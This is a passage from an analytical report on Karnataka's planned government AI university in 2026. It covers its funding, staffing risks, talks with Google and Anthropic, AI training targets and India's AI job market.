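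Lack of money is a third explanation. In a 2025 EducationWorld article, Ravishanker described an unofficial freeze on recruiting university teachers and linked it to a shortage of funds. All three explanations could be true. If quotas were the main obstacle, hiring should speed up noticeably in 2027, and if it does not, lack of money will look like the better explanation. KAIU would start without old legal disputes over appointments, but it would have to follow the same UGC rules and get its posts approved by the same finance department.

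### The nine universities the state nearly closed

In its last months in office, the BJP government used a single bill to create seven universities, in Kodagu, Chamarajanagar, Hassan, Haveri, Bidar, Koppal and Bagalkot, and to expand another in Mandya. The minister in charge said every district should have a university. The bill's financial memorandum allowed Rs 2 crore a year for each new university, according to Udayavani's *Karnataka assembly okays setting up of new universities in 7 districts*.

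The universities came into being in March 2023, two months before Congress won the state election. South First's *Future of 8 new Karnataka universities hangs in the balance* reported that by September most of them still had no buildings of their own and were working from postgraduate centres or government offices. Neither the previous government nor the new one had given them the money they needed.

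The state's Higher Education Council later calculated that the new universities, by then numbering ten, needed Rs 342 crore for their first five years, according to The Hans India's *Karnataka Plans To Close Nine New Universities, Citing Financial Constraints*. That is about Rs 6.8 crore a year for each university, more than three times the estimate on which the legislature approved them. The comparison is rough, because the memorandum covered only running costs and the council may have included buildings.

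Shivakumar, then Deputy Chief Minister, headed the cabinet sub-committee that reviewed the ten new universities. On 13 February 2025 it decided to close all but Bidar, the only fully functional one, according to unnamed sources in Lokmat Times' *K'taka govt to shut 9 new universities; Bidar varsity to escape axe* (2025). Three weeks later Shivakumar told the Assembly that the government would instead merge the universities with their parent institutions (Careers360, *Karnataka deputy CM announces merger of new universities with parent institutions*, 2025). Deccan Herald quoted him as saying, "Lecturers aren't willing to go to the new universities."

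Other ministers would not confirm either plan. Sudhakar told the Legislative Council that the government had not decided to close the universities, several options remained open and the opposition was misleading people (EducationWorld). In mid-March Siddaramaiah said the cabinet would decide after the sub-committee reported (The Week, *No decision yet on closing new universities*, 2025).

The cabinet seems never to have decided. In November 2025 ministers noted that the sub-committee had not reported after more than six months of work, and in March 2026 they were still waiting. At least three of the nine universities were still open in October 2026, when Rayareddy met the vice-chancellors of Mandya, Hassan and Chamarajanagar to go through their staffing, according to Star of Mysore's *Higher Education Minister holds review meeting of Mysuru, Hassan, Mandya and Chamarajanagar* (2026). Mandya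 alone had 92 teaching vacancies in March. Students can still enrol at these universities, but two years of doubt about their future must have made it harder to attract staff.

### Whether the state can afford another university

Karnataka has less room in its budget than it did a few years ago. The state expected to lose about Rs 15,000 crore in 2026–27 from a national cut in sales tax rates (Asianet Newsable). Five welfare schemes that Congress launched in 2023 will take Rs 51,286 crore, or 12 per cent of spending, according to PRS Legislative Research. The state's deficit rose from 2.14 per cent of its output in 2022–23 to 2.97 per cent in 2024–25.

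Even so, Rs 200 crore is about 0.05 per cent of a year's state spending, and Karnataka can find that much if ministers want to. The ten new universities needed even less, about Rs 68 crore a year between them, yet the government said it could not afford them. That had more to do with their low priority than with a shortage of money. KAIU has a much higher priority while Shivakumar is Chief Minister.

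The University Visvesvaraya College of Engineering (UVCE), an old state institution in Bengaluru with university status, is more comparable to KAIU than the district universities are. The state promised Rs 500 crore to make it something like an Indian Institute of Technology. By March 2026 it had paid Rs 100 crore and budgeted another Rs 100 crore for the coming year.

In early September the cabinet approved Rs 249 crore for what Udayavani (2026) calls "Visvesvaraya University", which could mean either UVCE or VTU. Three weeks later the state's most senior civil servant asked VTU to give Rs 250 crore of its own funds to UVCE, according to *VTU ಖಜಾನೆ ಮೇಲೆ ಸರ್ಕಾರದ ಕಣ್ಣು* (Hruthin, 2026). VTU had recently recovered Rs 610 crore from the tax authorities. The sum requested is so close to the sum approved that the cabinet had probably approved a project for UVCE and expected VTU to pay for it.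 If so, a cabinet can approve money for a university without providing new funds, and KAIU's supporters should ask where its Rs 200 crore will come from.

The state is still founding universities. At the end of October the cabinet approved one for tribal communities, on 120 acres at Challakere (Kannada Prabha (2026)). It will need teachers and an annual grant at the same time as KAIU.

Karnataka has had more trouble staffing its public universities than creating them. In his 2003–04 budget speech, the Chief Minister announced a women's university at Bijapur that would open that academic year, and the government treated the necessary change in the law as urgent (India Code). Two decades later, South First listed it among the universities with over 60 per cent of their teaching posts vacant.

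KAIU's location should help it recruit lecturers, since some who refuse to move to Koppal or Haveri may be happy to work in Bengaluru. But two of the nine universities on the closure list, Nrupathunga and Maharani Cluster, are also in Bengaluru, so being in the capital does not protect a university from a shortage of money. The city's technology companies will also compete with KAIU for AI specialists.

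The larger risk is that KAIU could lose political support after a change of government. The government that created the district universities lost power two months later, and its rival had little reason to rescue them. Karnataka's next state election is due by May 2028, when KAIU might have few students and no finished campus. Permanent teaching posts and a yearly grant, if the government approves them before then, would make the university harder to abandon than a one-off sum for construction.

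## July 2026: the announcement and what it promised

In July 2026 Shivakumar spoke about the AI university to three audiences from the technology industry. On 8 July he called it a proposal, on 14 July he announced it as settled, and on 24 July he asked companies to take the lead in building it. The plans included a 100-acre campus in Bengaluru, five regional campuses and several related projects, but no cost or opening date.

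### From proposal to announcement

Shivakumar appears to have first mentioned the university in public on 8 July, after a meeting that the state's IT department had organised with more than 200 GCC leaders. He told reporters there was a proposal and the government had "sought suggestions from everyone", according to Careers360.

Shivakumar said the companies wanted a transport plan and talked about research, centres of excellence and expanding beyond Bengaluru. They also told him that Karnataka needed to do more on policy compared with other states. They do not seem to have asked for a university, but the idea fit the meeting, since the official press release lists training and cooperation between industry and universities among the topics.

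Six days later Shivakumar opened Google I/O Connect India, Google's annual developer conference, at the Bangalore International Exhibition Centre. Entrepreneur India's *Google I/O Connect India 2026* (2026) reported that over 1,500 developers attended. Shivakumar told them that Karnataka would establish the university and an incubation centre called the AI Hub.

Six days is not long to collect and study suggestions from 200 companies, so Shivakumar had probably made up his mind before asking for them. But he said in the speech, as Rao reported, that the state would develop the university in consultation with industry, so the companies could still influence what kind of university it would be.

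### The promises

Some of the promises are better documented than others. The Press Trust of India's account of the speech, published by ThePrint, covers the university, the AI Hub and a general commitment to more data centres, but not the size of the campus or any campuses outside Bengaluru. Those details appear in Angel One's *Karnataka Set to Open India’s 1st Government-Led AI University* (2026), a news item on a stockbroker's website that cites unnamed "news reports". They probably come from a government statement or briefing rather than the speech.

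| Promise | Details given in July | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI university | In Bengaluru | Shivakumar's speech |
| AI Hub | Incubation centre for AI research and development | Shivakumar's speech |
| Main campus | 100 acres in Bengaluru | Angel One |
| Regional campuses | Kalaburagi, Belagavi, Hubballi-Dharwad, Mangaluru and Mysuru | Angel One |
| AI in schools | From Class 6 | Angel One; Shivakumar, on 24 July |
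| Data centres | Two "green" centres, one near Bengaluru and one on the coast | Shivakumar's speech, according to Rao |
| State AI policy | Rules for investment, research and business | Angel One |

The main campus would cover 100 acres (about 40 hectares), nearly 12 times the area of the planned NIELIT campus in Amaravati. But NIELIT expects thousands of learners a year on its smaller campus, so the acreage is a poor guide to how many students Karnataka plans to enrol. The government did not name a site.

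The five regional campuses would be in the north of the state, on the coast and in the south. They fit the government's effort to move technology jobs out of the capital. On 8 July Shivakumar had offered companies cheaper rents and permission for taller buildings if they opened offices in smaller cities. Four of the places he named (Mangaluru, Kalaburagi, Belagavi and Dharwad) are also planned campus sites. Companies would be more willing to move to a city that produced its own AI graduates.

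Staffing six campuses would be difficult, as Shivakumar knew from his review of the district universities. The five cities are bigger and better connected than Koppal or Haveri, and each already has a university nearby, so KAIU should be able to recruit more easily there. Even the University of Mysore, however, has many vacancies. Opening in Bengaluru first and adding the other campuses later would make staffing easier, but the July reports do not give the order in which the campuses would open.

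The AI Hub would support startups, companies and researchers, according to News Arena's *K’taka to set up India’s first Govt-run AI university, hub* (2026). An incubation centre usually provides young companies with workspace, advice and introductions to investors. The Hub does not need an act of the legislature, so the state could open it well before the university. Shivakumar does not seem to have said whether the Hub would belong to KAIU or have its own management and budget.

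The plans for data centres were less firm than some summaries suggested. Angel One reported that Karnataka "will establish" two, whereas Rao reported that the state was considering the locations. The idea also predated the announcement, as IT minister Priyank Kharge had talked in early June about a revised data centre policy that would favour Mangaluru and the coast. A guaranteed share of a new data centre would be valuable to KAIU because AI researchers need a lot of computing power, but nobody appears to have promised one.

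### What the university is for

Shivakumar gave KAIU three purposes: to train "world-class AI talent", to advance research, and to strengthen links between academia, industry and government. These call for different kinds of institution. Training large numbers of people for jobs requires many teachers and a syllabus that changes quickly. Research depends on a smaller group of permanent professors with doctoral students and expensive equipment. The third purpose could mean anything from internships to company seats on the governing body.

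A new university has to choose where to spend first, and the July plans do not settle whether Karnataka would start with research, as Abu Dhabi did, or with short courses, as NIELIT plans to. A 100-acre campus with five branches suggests mass teaching, but the talk of "world-class" talent and research suggests a more selective institution.

Shivakumar also said that Karnataka wanted to become one of the world's leading centres for "responsible" AI. The term usually means AI that is safe and fair, protects privacy and leaves someone answerable for its mistakes. He explained it mainly through useful applications, such as earlier diagnosis of disease and better advice for farmers. These are worthwhile aims, but an AI system can diagnose disease and still be unfair or fail to protect patients' records. The reports of the speech mention no commitment to teach AI safety or to have independent experts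 test the systems that the state uses, either of which would have given the term more substance.

### The offer to Google

In the same speech Shivakumar invited Google to work with the state in five areas, which ThePrint listed:

- developing AI tools for education, healthcare, agriculture and small businesses
- supporting startups that tackle Indian problems on a large scale
- giving students across Karnataka more opportunities to learn about AI
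- making the state "a global laboratory for responsible technology"
- deepening Google's commitment as a long-term partner

Only the third item on the list is close to the work of a university, and KAIU is not on the list. The offer included no sum of money, deadline or named project, so Google could have welcomed all of it without committing to anything.

Google does not seem to have replied publicly. Google's *Deepening our commitment to India’s AI ambition* (2026), the company's account of its conference announcements, mentions neither the university nor the offer. Free Press Journal (2026) quoted Preeti Lobana, who heads Google in India, on the need for "infrastructure and guardrails" as companies adopt AI, but reported no reply to Shivakumar. This silence is only weak evidence that Google was uninterested, since companies prepare such announcements well ahead and rarely respond to a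 politician's invitation on the same day.

Some of what Google announced overlapped with the offer. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, was bringing to India a free 56-hour course on building and adapting large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Universities can include the course in their programmes, and the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru had already started doing so. KAIU could presumably do the same without a special agreement. But 56 hours is roughly the teaching time of one ordinary university course, so it would fill only a small part of a degree.

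Google announced an AI assistant for teachers in the Atal Tinkering Labs, a central government network of school workshops. Google planned to bring it to 100 schools in 2026 and eventually to 10,000. The workshops serve pupils from Class 6 upwards, so the assistant could help with Karnataka's plan for AI lessons, at least in schools that have a workshop.

Google was making its big investment in AI infrastructure in neighbouring Andhra Pradesh. It had begun building what it also calls an "AI hub" in the port city of Visakhapatnam, as part of a $15 billion investment, according to Google. That hub consists of data centres and a landing point for undersea cables, and is unrelated to Karnataka's incubation centre. Karnataka, which was courting Google, had a better case for a university than for data centres, because the company has employed engineers in Bengaluru for over two decades, and they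 could teach part-time or supervise student projects.

### 24 July: industry to "take the lead"

Shivakumar spoke about the university again on 24 July, at a breakfast for chief executives ahead of November's Bengaluru Tech Summit, the state's annual technology conference. He said officials had held "detailed discussions with Google" about the university the day before. Neither side seems to have disclosed what they discussed, and Google had not publicly committed to anything.

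He then told the executives, "You should take the lead, and the government will stand beside you," the news agency IANS reported in *CM Shivakumar invites industry for Karnataka growth* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the "government-driven" university described ten days earlier. Deccan Chronicle's *CM DK Shivakumar Unveils Beyond Bengaluru Infra Plans* (2026) used the milder phrase "with industry participation".

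Shivakumar may only have been flattering an audience whose money and advice he wanted. But if he meant it literally, companies would have a large say in running the university, and KAIU would be less clearly a public institution. Companies know which skills they need now, and their engineers could keep the courses up to date. They have less reason to pay for basic research or for subjects that won't be useful for another ten years. A sensible division would give them influence over courses and internships but leave appointments and degree standards to academics.

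According to IANS, the speech also said the university would be a centre for "public digital access" as well as learning and innovation, and aim to bring AI education to rural students from Class 6. The university could write the lessons and train the teachers, since universities do not normally teach 11-year-olds. Shivakumar told reporters that the government still had to plan a curriculum, according to *Karnataka Plans AI University, Rural Education Push* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI.

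He asked the companies to invest in rural schools rather than those in towns, and to each adopt one government school with their CSR money. He said the state spends over Rs 1 lakh a year on each child in government education but still has too few teachers. That shortage could hold back AI lessons in villages more than the lack of a curriculum. The request could also reduce funding for KAIU, which by December was counting on CSR donations too, because a company that has just adopted a school may give less to a university.

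In the speech, Shivakumar also presented a Bengaluru Robotics and Innovation Zone, which appears to be the robotics and AI campus already included in Siddaramaiah's March budget. He said that the state's software exports had passed Rs 4.36 lakh crore. That is about 41 per cent of the Software Technology Parks' national total for 2024–25 but only 24 per cent of the Reserve Bank's, so his earlier figure of "nearly 40 per cent" was probably a share of the smaller total.

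### What the government left out

None of the July reports gives KAIU's cost, opening date or student numbers. They do not list courses or state whether the university would admit school-leavers, graduates or both. They also do not mention an entrance examination, fees, a vice-chancellor or how many teaching posts there would be.

The announcement gave no budget or timetable for KAIU, so nobody could judge whether 100 acres and six campuses were realistic. Those omissions are harder to excuse than the lack of settled courses, which a government can reasonably decide after announcing a university. Shivakumar was more specific about another plan at the same breakfast, promising a policy within 100 days to attract companies to smaller cities, with office space for as little as 50 cents per square foot.

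### First reactions

Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, the executive chairperson of the Bengaluru drug company Biocon, gave the clearest support of any named business leader. She attended the breakfast and told ANI that Bengaluru was "certainly the AI capital of the country" and that the work on its AI ecosystem was "really commendable". She also spoke of educating young people in AI and creating AI jobs. She praised the state's AI efforts in general, and ANI did not report any view from her on the university itself. Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, also attended, but IANS did not quote him.

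No named academic or opposition politician seems to have responded to the plan in July. Critics had little to examine because no cost, site or bill was available.

The nearest thing to an academic objection came earlier, about a different project. When Siddaramaiah promised a university devoted to *vachanas*, a form of medieval Kannada verse, Deccan Herald quoted a critic, Balli, as saying that "all specialised universities are facing a funds crunch". The newspaper also found that 11 universities in the state had no PhD admissions. One was the Dr B R Ambedkar School of Economics, a single-field university in Bengaluru, as KAIU would be. The comparison is imperfect because companies have more reason to fund AI than verse or economics. But they would most likely fund training and applied projects, so doctoral research at KAIU would still depend heavily on the state.

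## August to November 2026: the planning committee and training before the campus

In August 2026 Karnataka added to its plans for KAIU the goal of training about two lakh (200,000) people in AI before the university opens. Shivakumar discussed the idea with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, and in September a committee began planning both the training and the university. By early December the state had announced courses for 63,200 people, but it does not seem to have signed an agreement with any company about KAIU.

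### The talks with Anthropic

On 6 August Shivakumar met five Anthropic executives in Bengaluru, led by Michael Sellitto, the company's head of international policy. The IT minister, Priyank Kharge, had arranged the meeting, according to Business Today's *From AI classrooms to smarter governance* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Karnataka Partners Anthropic To Explore AI in Governance, Education* reported that Kharge's earlier talks with the company covered Claude certificates for students, professionals and businesses, and AI services in several languages.

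The fullest account of the August meeting is Deccan Chronicle's *Karnataka Govt, Anthropic Discuss Long-Term AI Partnership Across Key Sectors*, a Press Trust of India report based on a statement by the Chief Minister's office. Shivakumar described a plan to build the state's AI sector around the proposed university, large-scale training and support for startups. In a post on X afterwards, which ANI quoted in *Karnataka-Anthropic AI Collaboration* (2026), he listed "our AI University initiative" among the possible areas of cooperation. Neither report mentions a specific role for Anthropic in KAIU, such as designing courses or paying for professors. The delegation expressed interest in supporting AI research and training in higher education, but that could equally mean Karnataka's existing universities.

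The two sides discussed offering Claude certification through NIPUNA, the state's skilling scheme, to create one of India's largest groups of people with an AI qualification. Anthropic had already launched a technical certificate for firms that help other businesses adopt Claude, according to LexisNexis' *Anthropic invests $100 million into Claude AI programme*. Most students in Karnataka would probably need something more basic. The reports do not describe the NIPUNA course or its test.

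Shivakumar also proposed subsidised access to Claude for institutions such as VTU, the state's engineering university. It is unclear who would pay. Deccan Chronicle's wording suggests the state would subsidise the students, while that of The Week (2026) could equally mean a discount from Anthropic.

Another request concerned examination papers. Leaks are a recurring problem in India, and a single leak can force thousands of candidates to sit an exam again. Software could produce several versions of a paper shortly before the exam, so that fewer people would see them in advance, but papers could also leak from the software. Exam security also matters for the training plan, because employers will not value a certificate if candidates can buy the answers.

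| Subject | What happened at the meeting |
|---|---|
| KAIU | Shivakumar named it as an area for cooperation |
| Claude certificates | The two sides discussed offering them through NIPUNA |
| Claude for VTU and similar institutions | Shivakumar proposed subsidised access |
| Exam papers and fraud in government systems | Shivakumar asked for Anthropic's expertise |
| Tax collection and public services | The two sides identified possible pilot projects |
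| Healthcare and scientific research | The two sides discussed working with the Indian Institute of Science |
| Future talks | The two sides agreed to continue them |

The only agreement ANI reported was to keep talking. Its story appeared under the headline "Karnataka Partners with Anthropic", and Business Today wrote in its headline that the state "teams up" with the company, but both articles described talks about what the two might do. The Week more accurately called the partnership "potential".

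### The consultation committee

KAIU's consultation committee, whose members come from industry, academia and government, first met on 5 September. Its chair is Kris Gopalakrishnan, the Infosys co-founder who attended Shivakumar's breakfast for executives in July. The co-chair is N Manjula, the civil servant who heads the state's IT department.

The same two people lead Karnataka's Committee on Responsible Artificial Intelligence, which is writing a framework for the safe and transparent use of AI in public services, according to NDTV's *Karnataka Forms AI Committee For Ethical Use Of AI In Governance*. The framework could help KAIU by giving it something definite to teach about "responsible" AI.

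Gopalakrishnan knows what large software employers look for. He has also funded brain research at the Indian Institute of Science, so he may be less likely than most executives to treat a university mainly as a source of recruits.

The government had settled some of the plan before the committee met. On 8 August the Malayalam newspaper Madhyamam (2026) reported that the state would acquire 100 acres and bring a draft bill to the legislature's winter session. The committee had less than three months to influence the text the cabinet approved on 2 December.

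Under the committee's plan, companies and existing colleges would start training people immediately, while the state would build the university in phases. Only the university needs an act, a site and a vice-chancellor, so a delay to the bill need not hold up the training. But the training could become a substitute for the university, because the government could claim success in AI education after issuing two lakh certificates, even if KAIU had no professors.

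The committee does not seem to have published a roadmap or announced a second meeting by early December. It may have kept working in private, since officials had a bill to finish.

### Courses, teachers and certificates

The state has mentioned students, working professionals, people in startups and government employees as learners, and these groups need different courses. An engineering student should learn to build an AI system and test whether it works. A civil servant who uses AI to summarise applications mainly needs to know how to check the summaries and which citizens' data must never go into the system.

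Finding enough teachers for short courses is manageable. Teaching two lakh people in classes of 50 would take 4,000 classes. If each class lasted 56 hours, like the Google DeepMind course that some Indian universities already use, they would require 224,000 hours of teaching. About 280 full-time instructors could do that in a year, teaching 20 hours a week for 40 weeks. Companies could probably supply that many, or train college lecturers to do the work. The courses do not require permanent professors, whom the state has struggled to recruit for years.

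Rooms and computers may be a tighter limit. The 50 AI laboratories that the state approved for government colleges in June would be an obvious place for practical work, but the first phase covers only 23 institutions, according to Elets CIO's *Karnataka to Set Up 50 AI Labs in Government Colleges* (2026). If those 23 taught all two lakh people, each would have to train about 8,700, so much of the teaching would have to happen online, in private colleges or on companies' premises.

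Someone also has to vouch for the courses and certificates. Companies can judge whether a syllabus matches current work, but they are less suitable as the only examiners, because a company that writes a course, teaches it and marks the test has an incentive to pass people. India has a separate regulator for short qualifications, the National Council for Vocational Education and Training, which approves courses and recognises the bodies that award and assess them. VTU could instead examine the students and count the courses towards its degrees. That would take longer to arrange, but it would give students credit that other universities and public employers accept.

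### Judging the training by jobs and businesses

The committee proposed that the state judge the training by the jobs and businesses it creates. That is a much better measure than attendance or certificates, which organisers can increase without teaching anyone more. In November, for example, the state's Skill Development Department held a three-day Bengaluru Skill Summit with AI among its themes. *Bengaluru Skill Summit 2026 concludes with focus on future-ready workforce* (2026), a press release published by Business Standard, reported a total footfall of 9,500, which doesn't measure what visitors learned.

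Jobs are harder to count because the state would have to record each trainee's work and pay before the course and check both again, perhaps after six months and after a year. It could confirm many formal jobs through provident fund records, which list employers' retirement contributions for each worker, without relying on the training company's word. It could count new businesses through tax registrations, provided it checked later whether the firms were still trading.

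The state would also need to know how many trainees would have found work without the course. Suppose 60 per cent of trainees have jobs a year after the course, compared with 55 per cent of similar applicants who did not get a place. The training would then have raised employment by five percentage points, or 10,000 jobs among two lakh trainees. Simply counting the trainees in work would give 1.2 lakh, which includes those who would have found jobs without the course.

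If more people apply than the courses can take, the state could allocate places by lottery, which would give it a fair comparison group at almost no cost. It would need a separate measure for professionals who already have jobs, such as a rise in pay or a move to more skilled work. The state has to set all of this up before the first class, because nobody can reliably reconstruct trainees' earlier earnings two years later.

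### Two lakh, five lakh and 63,200

The two-lakh figure comes from a report on the Anthropic talks by Upadhyaya (2026) in the Kannada newspaper Kannada Prabha. Shivakumar put the proposal to the Anthropic delegation on 6 August, but the Press Trust of India and ANI did not mention the number in their accounts of the meeting. It looks more like a stated ambition than a formal target with a budget. The state plans to train two lakh people before KAIU opens, so the longer the university takes to open, the easier that is to achieve.

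Karnataka already had a much larger target. In February, Sharan Prakash Patil, then the minister for skill development, said the department aimed to train at least five lakh graduates a year in AI-related technologies. The state was setting up about five centres of excellence to do this, according to The News Minute's *Karnataka aims to lead in responsible AI*.

| Target | Announced | Who would receive training | Deadline |
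|---|---|---|---|
| At least five lakh a year | February 2026, by the skill development minister | Graduates | Every year |
| About two lakh | August 2026, by the Chief Minister | People in Karnataka | Before KAIU opens |
| 63,200 | November 2026, at the Bengaluru Tech Summit | Engineering and diploma students, and professionals | None reported |

The February target of training five lakh graduates a year is hard to believe. Roughly one crore people complete a course in Indian higher education each year, and Karnataka has about a twentieth of India's population, so five lakh would be close to everyone who graduates in the state. If the five centres did all the teaching, each would have to train one lakh graduates a year. The target is feasible only if "training" includes something as light as a few hours of online teaching.

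The two aims are also hard to reconcile. At five lakh people a year, the Skill Development Department would train two lakh in less than five months, so Shivakumar would hardly have needed to raise the smaller number with Anthropic. Either the February programme was running far below its target by August, or the Chief Minister had longer and more demanding courses in mind. Patil's target belongs to the Skill Development Department, while the committee's co-chair runs the IT department, so both departments could count the same student unless they keep a common register.

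The newest figure is the most believable. On 17 November, when Shivakumar opened the Bengaluru Tech Summit, the state announced six technology initiatives and a plan to give 63,200 people specialised training in new AI technologies, according to Coastal Digest's *Karnataka unveils six technology initiatives, plans AI training for 63,200 students* (2026). Such an exact number suggests that officials added up places on particular courses. It is just under a third of two lakh, though the state does not seem to have said whether it counts towards that aim.

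The university was apparently also a topic at the summit, since Deccan Chronicle's *Chief Minister DK Shivakumar Inaugurates Bengaluru Tech Summit 2026* (2026) lists it among its keywords. The summit would have been a natural occasion to announce a signed partnership, but no news of KAIU's partners, staff or opening date appears to have come out of it.

### Whether to start with short courses

The best argument for starting with short courses is that people need the skills now. Shalini Rajneesh, Karnataka's most senior civil servant, told a meeting at the Indian Institute of Science that she had been "hunting for people to work on my AI project", Deccan Herald reported. She said even the International Institute of Information Technology in Bengaluru could not supply enough data scientists and analysts. If KAIU admitted undergraduates in 2028, the first would graduate in 2031 or 2032. People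 could take a short course next month, and its teachers could revise it when the tools change.

Early courses would also show the planners which subjects attract applicants outside Bengaluru, which companies send good instructors and where students lack the mathematics to go further. KAIU could use this when it designs its degrees.

But Rajneesh was looking for data scientists, and a short course does not produce one, because the job needs statistics, programming and practice with messy data, which usually take years to learn. Short courses are more useful for people who want to use AI in a profession they already have. An accountant or a nurse may gain a lot from 50 hours of good teaching, but an unemployed graduate with the same certificate still has to compete with engineers.

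Anthropic's spending suggests what more in-depth training costs. In October it committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027, or $10,000 each. The first groups come from large companies such as Accenture, Deloitte and Morgan Stanley, according to Anthropic's *Claude Frontier Academy* (2026). If Karnataka spent all of KAIU's Rs 200 crore on its two lakh trainees, it would have Rs 10,000 (about $118) for each. Teaching is cheaper in India and beginners need less of it, but the gap is so wide that most of the two lakh would get an introduction to AI rather than a new occupation.

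Short courses are therefore a reasonable first step if the state is honest about what they can do. But they could compete with KAIU for the same officials and money. Courses train many people before an election, while a professor appointed in 2027 may take five years to graduate a first PhD student.

### Company influence on what students learn

If companies provide the courses, they will shape what people learn, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in Karnataka. It opened an office in Bengaluru in February 2026, its second in Asia after Tokyo. India was the second-largest market for Claude.ai, and Anthropic's annualised revenue there had doubled since October 2025, according to *Anthropic Opens Bengaluru Hub, Doubles India Revenue with Claude AI*. Three of the five executives who met Shivakumar had commercial jobs, including the one responsible for sales to the public sector, health and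 education. The other two worked on policy.

None of this is improper, and Karnataka is not the only state to work this way. Elets CIO reported that Uttar Pradesh has partnered with the software company Oracle to train three lakh learners in AI. But students who learn on one company's product tend to keep using it, and may later choose it for their employers. Subsidised access for VTU would therefore be good marketing for Anthropic as well as useful to students.

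Certificates from a company have advantages. The company knows its product better than any lecturer and can update the course within weeks. Employers that use Claude will want people who know it. Some of the knowledge also applies to other systems. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to databases and other software, and then gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit. A student who learns the protocol through Claude can use it with a competitor's model.

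Problems arise when a company's certificate replaces a public syllabus. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic is investing $100 million to train AI engineers*, says the company's new academy teaches "Claude-related AI skills". A company running such a course has little reason to explain when a rival's model is cheaper or more accurate, or when a task needs no AI at all. The course contents may also date quickly. A state that built its training around one foreign supplier would be exposed to changes in that supplier's prices and terms. The Week noted that several governments were still deciding how public institutions should use the most advanced models.

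Karnataka could accept the companies' help without giving them control of the syllabus. VTU, and later KAIU, could write the core course, set the exam, and have students compare models from at least two companies with one that anyone can download. Company certificates would then be optional. The state could also publish the terms of any agreement, including who pays for access and what happens to students' data. It is in a good position to insist on these conditions because it has been talking to both Google and Anthropic and has committed to neither.

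## 2025 and 2026: will AI training lead to jobs?

The economic argument for KAIU is that Karnataka has too few AI workers and training more people will get them jobs. India seems to be short of experienced specialists and researchers. The case is much weaker for beginners, because the companies reporting a shortage mostly want people with several years' experience. Trials of short courses also suggest that most trainees who find work would have found it anyway.

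### How many AI workers India lacks

NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) gives the closest thing to an official estimate. It puts India's demand for "AI talent" at 8 lakh to 8.5 lakh people in 2024, rising past 12.5 lakh in 2026. Supply was half of demand and growing by 15 per cent a year, while demand grew by 25 per cent. At those rates, the shortage would have risen from about 4 lakh people in 2024 to 7 lakh in 2026.

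The numbers come from the trade body NASSCOM, which helped produce the roadmap alongside the consulting firm BCG. NASSCOM's members benefit when the state pays to train their recruits. The roadmap does not appear to define AI talent or explain whether "demand" includes jobs that are already filled.

Other estimates of India's AI workforce range from 2.57 lakh to over 20 lakh, mainly because they count different people. The staffing company Quess counted 9.2 lakh AI professionals in June 2026, but only 2.57 lakh of them had core AI roles, and the rest did other jobs that now involve AI (Prokerala's *India's AI workforce reaches 9.2 lakh*, 2026). NASSCOM's widest measure includes everyone in the industry who has had AI training, which is over 20 lakh of its 59.5 lakh employees, but at most 3 lakh have advanced skills (The Pioneer's *India FY26 tech revenues grow 6.1%, says Nasscom*).

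Two staffing companies estimated India's AI talent shortage in autumn 2026. BinQle estimated a need for 14 lakh AI professionals against a pool of 4 lakh (Rediff's *India Faces Massive AI Talent Shortage By 2026* (2026)). TeamLease Digital analysed 37,000 technology roles and put the gap in generative AI skills at about 53 per cent (Prokerala's *Up to 60 pc talent shortage in GenAI, Cloud* (2026)).

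| Estimate | Who counts as an AI worker | Demand | Supply | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASSCOM, used by NITI Aayog | "AI talent", apparently undefined | Over 12.5 lakh in 2026 | About 5.5 lakh, from the growth rates | About 7 lakh |
| BinQle, October 2026 | "AI professionals" | 14 lakh | 4 lakh | 10 lakh |
| TeamLease Digital, September 2026 | People with generative AI skills | Over 10 lakh | About 4.7 lakh, from the percentage | About 5.3 lakh |
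| Quess, June 2026 | Specialists, and others whose jobs involve AI | 3.5 lakh roles to fill | 9.2 lakh | Not estimated |

Staffing companies earn money by filling vacancies, so they have a reason to describe workers as scarce. None of the four estimates comes from a researcher without a stake in the answer, though they could still be right.

Counting advertised jobs gives a much smaller number. The property consultancy CBRE found about 64,500 live AI listings on the job website Naukri in December 2025, with 25.4 per cent of them in Bengaluru (Free Press Journal's *Over 50% Of India’s AI jobs In Bengaluru, Delhi‑NCR* (2026)). That is about 16,400 listings in the city, or one for every 12 of the two lakh people the state plans to train. This comparison somewhat understates the jobs available, since listings turn over during the year and companies fill many jobs without advertising on Naukri.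 People can also use AI training in jobs that aren't labelled as AI.

Kharge has said that Bengaluru has over 100,000 AI professionals, according to CIO Insider. In August 2025 he said the state was asking companies how AI was affecting their workforce and would finish in about a month (The Week's *Karnataka to complete AI workforce impact survey in a month Priyank Kharge* (2025)). The survey could have provided better local evidence, but the state does not seem to have published the results.

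The shortage of researchers is easier to establish, because the figures do not depend on a staffing company's definition of an AI worker. India produces fewer than 500 AI-related PhDs a year, according to NITI Aayog, and the central government's AI fellowship supports only 100 doctoral students annually.

### Hiring at the software companies

Software services companies have long been the main employers of India's engineering graduates. In 2021–22, during the post-pandemic boom, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) hired about 100,000 "freshers" (recruits without work experience) and Infosys hired about 85,000. For 2026–27, TCS expects to hire 25,000 and Infosys 20,000, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026).

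The five largest companies together added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025. Much of the improvement comes from a low starting point, because TCS laid off nearly 20,000 people in 2025. Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight, expects the five to add at most 30,000 to 40,000 people over the full year to a combined workforce of over a million. Sangeetha G (2026) reported in *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* that the ratings agency Crisil expects net hiring to stay weak until at least March 2028.

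The companies have hired more freshers in 2026 than the net figures suggest. TCS hired 10,000 from July to September (Dhruvaraj, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*, 2026), and HCLTech hired 6,136 (Free Press Journal, *HCLTech Adds 6,450 Employees In September Quarter*, 2026). Infosys hired 8,000 over six months and Wipro 1,000. These four companies hired at least 25,000 freshers, but all five companies together grew by only 16,055, so the rest of their workforce must have shrunk by at least 9,000.

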